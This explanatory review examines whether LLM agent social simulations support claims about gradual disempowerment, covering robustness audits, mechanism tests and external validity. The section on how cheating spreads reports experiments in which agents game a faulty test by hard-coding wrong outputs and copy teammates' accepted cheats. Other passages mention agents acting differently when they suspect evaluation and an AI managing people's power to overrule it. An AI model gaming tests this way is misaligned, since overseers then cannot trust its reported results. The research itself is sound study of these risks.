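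The experiment that measured this effect separately was about social balance. The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in the 1940s that people prefer consistent relationships, so two friends should share their enemies. Cisneros-Velarde tested this in 2024 by giving each agent a list of who was friends with whom and asking for its new opinion of the others. Every model in the audit recognised the theory, and agents often cited Heider in their reasoning before deciding whom to like. The auditors then removed the list and let the agents work out one another's loyalties from group discussion, which alone made almost no difference to the share of balanced relationships. The share dropped by 14 points once the agents also had varied profiles, and by 26 points in total, from 60.7% to 34.4%, once the prompts no longer gave the theory away. An agent that befriended two agents who disliked each other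 now usually noticed the tension and kept both friends.

When the auditors deleted the sentence about confirmation bias from the prompt in the fake news experiment, the average share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%. A gap of 16 points remained when they reworded the rest of the prompt, so the drop was not just a reaction to any change in wording. Without the sentence, agents often asked for independent verification. In nearly all runs with a scientific falsehood, such as a story about hurricanes on the equator, all the agents disbelieved the story within five rounds.

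In 2025 a different team had simulated the telephone game, with 15 agents passing a message along a chain. The message survived well, but the agents had been told to pass it on "as accurately as possible". When the auditors removed those words, the message decayed faster. The difference between this chain and one told to be as inaccurate as possible was no longer statistically significant, though it narrowly missed the threshold.

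In 2025, Cho and colleagues reported a herd effect, in which agents changed their answers to match a majority. The majority existed only as a line of text saying how many others had chosen each option. When the auditors replaced this line with a round-table discussion, the effect weakened and in some settings disappeared. The odds that an agent would change its answer were about one and a half times as high in the original design as in the discussion.

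The auditors reproduced the fifth finding. In 2023, De Marzo and colleagues added agents to a network one at a time and told each newcomer how many friends the others had. A few agents became very popular, as happens in real networks. The auditors hid the numbers and let agents choose friends after talking to them, and the distribution of friendships was statistically indistinguishable from the original. They used 300 agents instead of 2,500 to save money. Because models prefer some names to others, the original researchers had to keep shuffling the agents' names, but the auditors' version didn't need this correction.

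The claim in the audit's abstract that findings "often vanish or reverse" is somewhat stronger than these figures support. Balance and belief in fake news both fell by roughly two fifths, the herd effect shrank, and only the telephone game came close to a reversal. Some of the new designs also test something different. People on social media see how many others liked a post, so an agent's response to a bare count could be worth studying. A weaker response to a discussion doesn't prove that the response to the count was an artefact.

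### One persona in three formats

Researchers can remove a leading instruction once someone points it out, but other choices in the set-up are harder to recognise as choices. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that such choices can have large effects. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation. In each of ten rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets five points and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns a player more points within a round, but two players who cooperate throughout earn 30 points each, compared with 10 each if both always defect.

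Ye and colleagues gave every agent the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. They wrote the persona in three formats (a paragraph of prose, a descriptive list and a table) and ran each version 30 times. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

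A follow-up by the same researchers, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), gives slightly different figures. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of their moves with the prose persona and 23.0% with the list, while DeepSeek's largest gap between formats was 7.7 percentage points. Researchers who used only one of these two formats could have published opposite conclusions about how cooperative GPT-5.2 agents are, depending on which one they chose. Testing all three formats on DeepSeek would have shown them little sign of the problem.

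Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the moves in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting, raised cooperation, while showing the history of the game as a story instead of a table made little difference. A researcher looking at these changes beforehand could not have known which could produce a misleading result.

The follow-up also compared games between two agents with games against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. For GPT-5.2, switching from prose to a list changed cooperation by 27 points on average against the fixed strategies and by 75 points between two agents, probably because each agent reacts to the other's first defections. The effect was also larger between two agents for Claude and Gemini, but about nine points smaller for DeepSeek. Tests on single agents are therefore a poor guide to how sensitive a whole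 society will be, and can underestimate or overestimate it depending on the model.

### An echo chamber that depends on its network

In Ye and colleagues' second experiment, 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a simulated social network for 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed opinion and saw only its neighbours' posts, which it could repost, reply to or ignore. The main measure was the share of interactions between agents on the same side.

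The result depended on who was connected to whom at the start. With few links between like-minded agents, 46% of interactions were between agents on the same side. A modest increase in such links raised this share to 54%, turning a mostly mixed conversation into a mild echo chamber. Ye and colleagues also varied which side held the best-connected positions. The share then ranged from 69% to 76%, so there was an echo chamber in every case, though its strength varied.

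They don't treat this sensitivity as a fault. Real networks differ in how closely they connect like-minded people, so the result shows when a claim about echo chambers holds. But the format of a persona has no counterpart in society, so a result that depends on it is probably about the software.

Some settings fall between these two cases, and the results for them differ between the two papers. In the first paper, doubling the number of posts that agents saw strengthened the echo chamber, while agents' memory length and how often they became active made no significant difference. In the follow-up, activity mattered for all four models and memory length for three, but the number of posts had little effect for any model. Stricter statistics can't fully explain the change, because the size of the effect also changed. For GPT-5.2, the effect of the number of posts on one measure of contact between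 like-minded agents fell from 0.030 to 0.001. Even the results of a test for artefacts can apparently depend on details of the set-up.

### Why believable simulations can mislead

Many researchers have validated their simulations mainly by asking whether they look believable. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 papers that used language models to simulate human social behaviour. Subjective judgement was the main form of validation in 22 papers and the only one in 15. The judges were usually experts (often the researchers themselves), paid online workers or language models. In the worst cases, a model assessed its own output.

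About half the papers made an objective comparison with outside evidence, but often of the wrong thing. For example, researchers studying how a recommendation algorithm affects users might check whether the simulated posts read like real ones, even though the algorithm's effects depend much more on when and how users react to each other. Other researchers compared their results with patterns known from social science. This is risky too, because the model may just be reproducing patterns it learned from the published research.

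An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), adds that most of the papers relied on a single run and that none thoroughly tested whether its results held when the settings changed. One person classified all the papers. The search ended in March 2025, so practice may have improved since, but the PIMMUR audit, which covers another year of work, still found that only 36.1% of studies compared their results with human data.

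In the follow-up, Ye and colleagues rewrote the personas of the GPT-5.2 agents in the echo chamber from bullet points to prose. The agents chose the same type of action as before 99.7% of the time but directed it at the same target only 55.1% of the time. More of their replies and reposts went to the other side, and the network of interactions became noticeably less divided. A reader of transcripts would miss this, because both versions would probably have looked equally natural in a few sample conversations. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* warns that a small selection of transcripts can also hide how much runs differ, as they do in the re-implementation of Emergence World.

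### How much checking a claim needs

A robustness audit tests whether a result survives reasonable changes of prompt, model, memory, network or random seed. Ye and colleagues propose that the audit should become more demanding as the claim becomes stronger:

- **Exploratory claims** suggest a possible dynamic or a hypothesis. They need only modest checks, but researchers should still show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model.
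- **Mechanism claims** say why an outcome occurs. They need tests of the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the way the outcome is measured.
- **Policy claims** say what an intervention would do. They need the most thorough audit, because readers may take a simulated effect for a reliable prediction.

A simulation needs an even stricter audit if it is open-ended or if its subject has high stakes, such as public health or financial markets. By this standard, a simulated town used to support advice on AI policy would need close to the strictest audit possible. A simulation meant only to show that an outcome can happen needs much less. For example, if citizens lose their influence with one persona format but keep it with another, the loss is still shown to be possible under the first format, but the researchers have no good evidence about its mechanism.

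Ye and colleagues also list things to vary. Eight are parts of the simulated system, including the model, memory, population and network. Five concern only how the researchers present that system to the agents, such as format, wording and the order of instructions. Researchers should write down their claim first, decide which changes ought to matter to it, and state before seeing the results which outcomes would mean the claim still holds. They then report the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. Finding that a change has no statistically significant effect is not enough to call the claim robust, since the study may have been too small to detect the effect.

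Ye and colleagues accept two objections. The first is that every empirical method is sensitive to set-up choices. They reply that other fields have developed standard ways of dealing with this, while research on agent societies has not. The second is that a robust result about agents may not be true of people. It can hold under every change of wording and still be wrong about people if all the versions share the same mistake.

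Cost is a more practical obstacle. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simple simulation of 100 agents that needs 100,000 short calls to a model, which would have cost about $5 at OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025. If its designers made five choices with three options each, testing every combination 30 times would take 7,290 runs and cost about $36,000. Changing one choice at a time would take 330 runs and cost less than $2,000, but would miss any effect that appears only when certain options are combined. Agents with long memories cost far more per call. Ye and colleagues therefore advise researchers to concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim, try several alternatives for each, and use more than one family of models before saying anything about AI agents in general.

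### When the agents are the subject

*The PIMMUR Principles* applies to claims about human society and explicitly excludes studies of how groups of machines behave. The exclusion makes sense. If researchers want to know how AI agents would manage a shared resource, the model's biases are part of what they are studying, and human data would be irrelevant. Identical agents may even be realistic, because companies could deploy thousands of copies of one model.

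A prompt that pushes agents towards some behaviour is a flaw in a study if no real owner would write it, or if the researchers attribute the prompted behaviour to the model itself. Otherwise it may be acceptable, because deployed agents also act on instructions.

Recognition matters if agents act differently when they think a situation is a test. The audit doesn't establish whether deployed agents differ from tested ones in this way, and the error could go in either direction. Agents might share a simulated fishery carefully because they suspect they are being evaluated, which would make AI agents look safer than they are. They might also empty it because they have read that shared resources end in ruin, which would make them look more dangerous than they are. Researchers couldn't tell from the catch alone whether either of these had caused the agents' behavior.

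Sensitivity to wording can itself be a finding. Companies write instructions for their agents in many formats, and few are likely to consider how a bulleted list affects cooperation with other companies' agents. If GPT-5.2 agents in real markets reacted as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a routine rewrite of a prompt could change how a large group of them behaves. The difference between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek suggests that a change of model could do the same. Such a population would be hard to predict and therefore hard to steer, which is relevant to gradual disempowerment however the agents usually behave. So far the evidence comes from pairs of agents with matching personas in a ten-round game. It does not show how a mixed population would behave, where differences in format might cancel out.

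A simulation of gradual disempowerment would contain some agents that represent AI systems and others that represent people, so the same trait of a model could be a legitimate finding in the first group and an artefact in the second. Suppose AI advisers gradually take over a town's decisions and the simulated citizens let them. If the advisers are persuasive, that is a fact about the model. But if the citizens run on the same model, they may agree with the advisers because they were trained on the same data, which would look like people deferring to AI. A simple first check would be to run the citizens on several other models.

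The argument for gradual disempowerment has been public since 2025, so a model trained on it could also act out the decline it describes, much as agents acted out Heider's theory. Researchers can easily check for this by showing the prompts to several models and asking what the experiment is about. They can also avoid leading questions, for example by asking citizens to describe their week instead of asking whether they still feel in control. For social experiments in general, the auditors suggest the more radical remedy of using models trained only on historical texts from before the experiments existed. The training data would then not include the argument for gradual disempowerment, but it would not cover AI either, so researchers would have to explain AI in the prompt.

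## What would show that a particular mechanism produced the outcome?

Suppose the citizens of a simulated town lose their say over the budget in run after run, and the result passes every robustness audit. The researchers would know that the loss doesn't depend on a quirk of wording, but they wouldn't know what caused it. The town might have stopped needing the citizens' taxes, the citizens might have come to rely on AI advisers, or competition might have driven out the officials who listened to people. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so advice based on the wrong cause could be useless.

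### One pattern, several causes

A simulation can produce the right outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the real one. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, for example, can multiply numbers correctly, but most people don't multiply that way. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* borrows this example from the philosopher Carl Craver.

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) simulated a block of 32 homes in mid-century America, where each agent was a white or Black household that could decide to move. White households left at a rate of 5.8% per half-year and Black households at 3.4%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. The researchers then added one sentence to every household's profile, which in separate runs expressed a dislike of being in the minority, a preference for neighbours of one's own kind,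 prejudice against other families, or an expectation that similar neighbours would soon leave. All four attitudes widened the gap, to between 4.5 and 6.8 points. Someone who saw only that white households were leaving faster could not have told which attitude was responsible.

### Levels of plausibility

*Mechanism Plausibility* grades simulations by how much their builders have committed themselves to. Each level requires everything in the levels below it.

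| Level | What the researchers add | Example: a simulated social network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply freely while the researchers watch |
| 1 | An outcome they can measure | They define polarisation as clusters in the agents' sentiment scores and adjust the simulation until clusters appear |
| 2 | A hypothesis about the cause, and a statement of what each part of the simulation represents | They propose that users favour posts they agree with and that the feed amplifies this by promoting popular posts |
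| 3 | Evidence that could count against the hypothesis | They take the agents' opinions from a survey, copy a real platform's ranking method, and find that weakening the feed's effect reduces polarisation |

A level 1 simulation may be good enough to forecast polarisation on similar networks. It can't show what a change to the feed would do, because the polarisation might come from the prompts or from who follows whom rather than the feed. According to *Mechanism Plausibility*, many researchers test policies on such simulations anyway, treating believable agents as evidence of what causes the social outcome.

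Any relevant evidence places a simulation at level 3, and better evidence moves it higher within that level. The scale doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Its fictional end point is level Ω, where researchers would know that the simulated mechanism is the real one. They can't reach it, partly because they can never tell from a failed test which of a model's many assumptions was wrong, and partly because each mechanism they confirm raises new questions about how its parts work.

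The most useful evidence in the social network example comes from weakening the feed, because the researchers change the suspected cause and see whether the outcome changes too. The survey data make the agents more realistic but would fit several explanations of polarisation equally well.

### Testing a cause by changing it

Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure with four steps. The first is to build a world in which the outcome can change. When households could take as many actions as they liked, they chatted and did chores, and decisions to move appeared in only one of six trial runs. When households were limited to one action per period, such decisions appeared in all six. The team also fixed a software fault that had prevented some of the moves from being carried out. They then froze the settings before testing any suspected cause, so that they could not tune the world to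 favour a particular result.

Next, they write each suspected cause as a one-sentence rule, in several wordings with the same meaning, and predict the direction of its effect. They then run the simulation with and without the rule, keeping the model, background text and starting conditions the same. The difference between the two runs is the rule's effect. They repeat this comparison across models and wordings, then rank the rules by average effect divided by its standard deviation across the comparisons. Prejudice widened the gap most, by 4.3 points, but dislike of being in the minority ranked higher because its effect of 3.6 points was more consistent.

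The last step is to read the traces (the complete records of prompts and responses) and check whether the agents did what the explanation requires. Households that expected others to leave moved earlier than usual, on average in period 7 instead of period 11. This timing fits an explanation based on expectations better than one based on a wider gap alone.

The team tested 23 rules in four simulated worlds, and 12 had a clear effect in the predicted direction. The most thorough test was a game in which four players could contribute credits to a shared project and pay to punish one another. The researchers compared each rule with its baseline in 268 combinations of model and wording. Telling players to take the option that left them the most credits cut the share of decisions to contribute by 78.6 percentage points, and all 26 versions of the sentence had a large effect. Half the versions of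 a sentence about a dislike of ending up with less than others moved contributions in the opposite direction from the one predicted. A sentence about matching others' expected contributions raised contributions by 12 points when placed at the end of the profile, but by only about 4 when placed near the beginning.

Some rules changed the outcome in a way that contradicted the explanation behind them. In another world, players contributed to a shared project, saw what their group had given, and then moved to a new group. Players whose profile told them to do what people around them were doing gave more, as a theory of spreading cooperation predicts, but they already gave more in the first round. They had not yet seen anyone else's contribution, so copying could not explain that increase. In the game with punishment, telling players that they were willing to spend to make a point added 15.6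 punishments per run to a baseline of 6.7. Punishment was supposed to sustain cooperation. The average contribution did rise, but the share of decisions to contribute fell by 2.7 percentage points.

Even a matching trace doesn't prove an explanation, because the experiment changes only the sentence and not each later step. To test whether cooperation spreads by copying, researchers would have to hide other players' contributions in some runs. Giving agents an attitude also doesn't show where that attitude comes from. If researchers write profiles instructing officials in a simulated town to value efficiency above all, and the officials then ignore citizens, the researchers learn what the instruction does but not whether automation would make officials think that way.

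### A betting market with a numerical prediction

Some theories about a mechanism predict a specific number, which an experiment can check. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 agents that know more get richer by the amount that theory predicts. Qian, an independent researcher, published the predictions and the largest acceptable errors before running the simulations they applied to.

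The agents bet in a pool. Each divides its wealth among the possible results in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and those who bet on the actual result share the pool in proportion to their stakes on it. Suppose two agents with 100 credits each bet on a coin toss. One has seen that the coin landed heads and puts all 100 on heads, while the other hasn't seen it and puts 50 on each side. The informed agent placed 100 of the 150 credits bet on heads, so it receives two thirds of the 200-credit pool, about 133 credits, and the other agent receives about 67.

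Economists often measure growth by the natural logarithm of the factor by which wealth changes. Here it is ln(1.333) = 0.288 for the informed agent and ln(0.667) = −0.405 for the other, a gap of 0.693. Knowing the result of a fair coin toss is worth ln(2) = 0.693 nats, where a nat is a unit of information, and the uninformed agent has none. The gap in growth therefore equals the gap in information:

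G(a) − G(b) = I(a) − I(b)

G is an agent's average growth per round and I is its information. The odds affect both agents equally, so they cancel out. The gap also compounds, so if the same two agents kept betting this way, the informed one would double its wealth relative to the other every round and be 1,024 times as rich after ten.

In the main test, agents received partial information about three coin tosses and stated how likely each combination was. Qian calculated what bets at those probabilities would earn. The largest error was 0.046 nats, just within the limit of 0.05. This is weaker confirmation than it may appear, because the law is a mathematical identity for agents that state correct probabilities and bet accordingly. Qian's calculation guaranteed that the bets matched the stated probabilities, so the test mainly shows that this model reasons well about simple odds.

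A live market in which agents chose their own bets is closer to a test of the mechanism. Three agents observed the same coin tosses through different sensors. One sensor was reliable, one was wrong 10% of the time, and one was wrong 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the agent with the reliable sensor held at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five markets. In four of them, the agents ranked in the same order by wealth as by sensor accuracy. In the fifth, the other two agents tied at zero.

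Qian also predicted when a related effect should reverse. Extra information usually adds less to a group that already knows a lot. It should add more when, for example, one agent sees a random coin and another sees only whether that coin matches the result, because neither clue is useful alone but together they reveal the result. An agent that received both clues gained 0.621 of the possible 0.693 nats, so the second clue was worth more alongside the first than alone. Correctly predicting such an exception is better evidence for a mechanism than another case of the usual effect, because a rival explanation is less likely to predict the same exception.

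One prediction about the live market was that two agents with identical information would stay equally rich, but they did so in only two of the four markets that Qian could score. Agents tended to bet everything on one result, so if one of the pair bet differently and lost, it could never bet again. Someone who saw only the final wealth could easily have mistaken the lucky agent for a better-informed one. Similarly, if AI firms ended up owning everything in a simulation, they might have won because they were more capable or because the rules made an early loss permanent.

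The first attempt at the live market also went wrong. The software could read only 36% of the agents' replies and replaced the rest with evenly spread bets, and these bets largely determined who got rich. Qian had set a minimum standard for readable replies in advance, and so caught the fault and reran the market.

### A model that never applied

Qian's other experiment tested whether a population of agents responds smoothly to incentives. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. Position 0, the one their controllers wanted, paid a bonus of γ. A competing reward rose towards position 12, where it paid 12g, and agents earned a little extra by joining their neighbours. Misalignment was the average distance from position 0, and the model predicted that

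misalignment ∝ V × g / γ

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. If V and g stay the same, doubling the bonus should halve misalignment. This is a formal version of the common intuition that a bit more oversight makes AI a bit better behaved.

The model applies only while agents stay spread out, so Qian required V to be at least 5.31, a quarter of what random scatter would give. In 72 runs, eight for each of nine combinations of g and γ, V never exceeded 4.85 and its median was zero. Under the rules Qian had set, the experiment therefore could not answer the question. The model might still be correct for a population that stays diverse.

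The agents gathered in one place instead. When the bonus exceeded the highest competing reward, all twenty chose position 0 in every run. When it was smaller, they usually gathered at or near position 12. Under identical settings, with a bonus of 6 and a top reward of 8.4, seven runs ended near the reward and one near position 0. Qian infers that an intervention on such a population either shifts it from one state to another or has almost no effect.

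This inference may not extend far beyond the experiment. The agents were copies of one model and could read the payouts in their prompts, so identical agents picking the larger number could explain much of the pattern. Qian also reports that raising the bonus by 0.5 had no effect, while lowering g by 0.5 moved every agent to position 0. But g is multiplied by 12, so this cut reduced the top reward by 6 credits. Because the two changes differed so much in size, the result doesn't show that removing bad incentives works better than strengthening oversight.

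### How cheating spreads among agents

A population can go wrong through imitation as well as through incentives. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 pre-registered experiments on whether agents learn to cheat from one another. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played, and about 16,000 of that total ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

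Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer just for that test. 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled with whether it had passed the tests and been accepted.

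In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid describes this as spontaneous, but then traces it to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among lone agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read it. Without this follow-up, readers could have mistaken the effect of an instruction for an effect of teamwork.

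Once a teammate's accepted cheat was in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These records came from live teammates, so a problem that made cheating tempting could have caused both the first cheat and the later ones. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record and changed one detail at a time. Some of the results for GPT-5.6 Luna were:

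| Change | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| One warning from an honest agent about an unlabelled cheat | 76% | 15% |
| Two such warnings | 76% | 3% |

Vaid considers whether an accepted cheat acts as permission or simply shows agents a method that works. Agents who read the acceptance sentence cheated even when they had nothing to copy, which supports the permission explanation. But in an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated, which suggests that seeing the method also matters. Both probably contribute. In practice, a system that only marks cheats as rejected would still let agents see the method.

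To see whether cheating could spread further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others were planted to be always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, or to only 12% if the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%. This comparison isolates the effect of exposure less well than the label experiments, since Vaid planted only the first cheater and did not decide who would be exposed later. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

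How agents respond to an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the cheat. Mawer attributes the difference from Vaid's results to rules about what gets accepted, but the choice of model could explain it just as well. Claude models don't always resist copying cheats, though. Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

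Similar behaviour outside such experiments is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged those agents more than it spread cheating to others. Vaid could distinguish these effects by choosing which agents saw a cheat.

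Gradual disempowerment through culture would require bad norms that outlast the agents who started them, and Vaid's evidence for this is weaker. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). The norm hardly persisted when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes (39% versus 32%).

### Which mechanisms of disempowerment are ready to test?

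To test a mechanism of gradual disempowerment, researchers need a cause they can change, a measure of influence, and a prediction that would not follow from a rival explanation. The published accounts differ widely in how many of these they include.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives the most precise account, a formal model of a person and an AI adviser. With probability ε the person acts as the adviser directs, and with probability 1 − ε they do what they would have done anyway. Reliance on the adviser, ε, grows with use and fades with disuse, so an adviser can use its current influence to gain more later. Researchers could vary how often the adviser speaks, withhold its advice for a while, and measure whether ε rises and falls as predicted. With simulated people, they could also observe what a person would have done anyway by running a copy that receives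 no advice. The model omits people who use advice to make a different plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks another route. Real users may do this often, and a test should record it separately.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about taxes is less formal but also suitable. It implies that a simulated government should respond less to its citizens as more of its revenue comes from AI firms. Researchers could change the source of revenue while keeping the total constant, and measure how closely the budget follows what citizens want. They should not tell the officials to favour taxpayers, since that would build in the link they are trying to test.

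Other accounts are chains of plausible steps. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), distorted culture leads to distorted politics, which leads to bad economic regulation and faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. The paper calls culture the entry point of this spiral. Researchers could test that claim by starting the disturbance in culture in some runs and in the economy in others, but they would first have to define a measure of distorted culture. Sahoo has an equation for people's declining capacity to contest decisions, but describes only in words how the problem spreads between domains. In that description, elections continue while power moves to the systems that generate policy recommendations, and human values disappear from view because they "fail optimization". Almost any simulation result would fit this description without a measure of where power lies.

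Different mechanisms can also produce the same outcome. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise competition among many systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives a similar loss of human influence without competition, from a single AI system that aims at human welfare and finds it worthwhile to manage people's power to overrule it. A simulation could compare towns with one AI provider and towns with several. If citizens lost influence equally fast in both, competition would not be necessary for the result. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* connects gradual disempowerment to two more familiar threats, misaligned AI and the concentration of power. Researchers would therefore also have to track who gained the influence that citizens lost, since it might have gone to a few owners of AI firms rather than to AI.

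### Resistance as a mechanism

Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for including nothing that slows the drift, and names several mechanisms that could slow or redirect it. They include public expectations, political mobilisation, differences between countries, early choices that become locked in, and individuals who become attached to AI or rebel against it. Mobilisation has precedents in the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in the film and television writers who went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. People who feel that a machine is limiting their freedom may resist it for that reason alone, while those whose jobs depend on AI may organise to defend it.

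These examples make a smooth decline less believable, but they do not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also leaves later research to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive, so his alternatives are no easier to test than most of the scenarios he criticises.

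*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* offers the best available reply, although it addresses specialists who expect one part of society to rescue another. Economists may trust the state to regulate the economy, for instance, while political scientists trust culture to restrain the state. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all these systems are coming to depend less on people at the same time, so each is less able to support the others. The same point applies to some of Jedlička's mechanisms, such as the writers' strike, which put pressure on studios because they needed writers. It applies less to voting, because voters can elect a government that restricts AI even if nobody needs their labour, provided that elections still decide who governs.

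Researchers could test this disagreement by building otherwise identical towns that differ in how much of the work AI can do, and allowing citizens to strike, protest and vote in only some of them. If Jedlička is right, citizens who can resist should keep more influence even in highly automated towns. If the reply is right, resistance should help less as automation increases, and strikes should lose their effect first. In a fair test, a strike would have to reduce the town's output by as much as the work that AI could not take over.

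## When does a finding carry over from a simulation to a real economy or state?

Suppose researchers build such towns and find that citizens who can strike keep their influence longer. They would know what strikes do in those towns, but not whether strikes would do the same in France. This is the problem of external validity, which economists were debating about their own laboratory experiments long before language models existed.

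### The debate over laboratory economics

The economist Vernon L. Smith studied small markets in which people traded for real money. In one of his examples, the experimenter gives each buyer a schedule of cash payments for holding different quantities of an otherwise worthless token. Each additional token raises the total payment by less than the one before. Because the schedule sets these amounts, the experimenter knows exactly what another token is worth to each buyer.

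Smith's precept of parallelism holds that findings about people and institutions in such a market also apply outside the laboratory if similar conditions hold there. Some findings meet this test easily. For example, the growth law in Qian's betting market should hold in any pool where all bettors face the same odds and bet in line with accurate beliefs. A claim about governments would depend on conditions that nobody could list so briefly.

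Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, doubted that conditions in the laboratory are usually similar to those outside it. In their model, people's choices depend on money, how closely others watch them, the context of the decision, and how the experimenter selected the participants and tasks. A student who splits ten dollars with a stranger while a researcher watches may be more generous than the same student selling a car. Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics* explains that money should matter more as the stakes rise, so experiments with small stakes may overstate altruism. Experimenters also can't control participants' habits and past experiences.

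The course essay *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024) is about the economist Colin Camerer's reply. Camerer argued that many experiments test a general principle and were never meant to imitate a particular place. He also argued that when researchers had matched a laboratory task closely to a real one, the results mostly agreed. This defence is less useful for studying gradual disempowerment, because there is no real case to match.

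### The extrapolator's circle

Parallelism requires similar conditions, but it is hard to find out whether the conditions are similar. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. People study a model because they can't study the target well enough directly. To show that the model is a good guide, they need to know that the same causes operate in the target, but if they knew that, they wouldn't need the model.

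Trott points out a flaw in the shortcut of assuming that a finding carries over unless someone knows of a relevant difference. The less anyone knows about either system, the easier it becomes to justify extrapolating from one to the other.

Steel's own solution is to compare the model with the target at only some of the steps between cause and effect. Researchers first work out the chain of causes in the model, then compare the two systems at the steps where the target is most likely to differ. A late step that every effect must pass through is especially informative, because any earlier difference that matters should show up in it.

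Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause liver cancer in rats, but studies found no such effect in mice. People exposed to them also had more liver cancer, but many of these people had hepatitis B, which also causes it, and researchers could not deliberately poison volunteers. They instead compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poison also damaged DNA in living rats in much the same way as in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers could therefore conclude, without following the whole process in a living person, that rats were the better guide to humans.

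A similar comparison might work for a town council that lets AI draft its budget. In a simulation, officials might stop writing alternatives, then stop amending the drafts, until the budget no longer followed what voters wanted. Researchers could measure a late step in this chain, the share of drafts that officials amend, both in the simulation and in real councils that use AI. This check would be less reliable than the one on liver cells, because citizens could also lose influence outside the council, such as through a shrinking tax base, and the amendment rate would not reveal it.

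Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, identifies a more general limit. In the aflatoxin case, the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in humans, and the question was whether one had caused the other. Social scientists more often want to predict the effect of something that has not yet happened in the target. Khosrowi's example is a programme that reduced malaria in one region by giving out free bed nets. It will work elsewhere only if people hang the nets over their beds, and some may use them for fishing instead. Statistics from a region where nobody has handed out nets can't show how people there will use them. Researchers could find out by handing out nets there, but then they wouldn't need the first study.

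Researchers can still test parts of the chain. They can catch local mosquitoes and check that the insecticide kills them, and they can ask residents what they would do with a free net. Khosrowi recommends qualitative evidence like the residents' answers, but warns that people may misjudge or misreport what they will do. Predictions about gradual disempowerment have the same problem. Officials can say how they would treat an AI adviser that was usually right, but their answers may be wrong because few of them have worked with one for ten years.

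### A formula for the simplest case

In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim, computer scientists who study causation, observe that the literature on the subject consists largely of warnings about what might go wrong. They explain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because warnings make a writer look prudent, while explicit assumptions invite criticism. Pearl and Bareinboim instead set out to state the assumptions under which a result does carry over.

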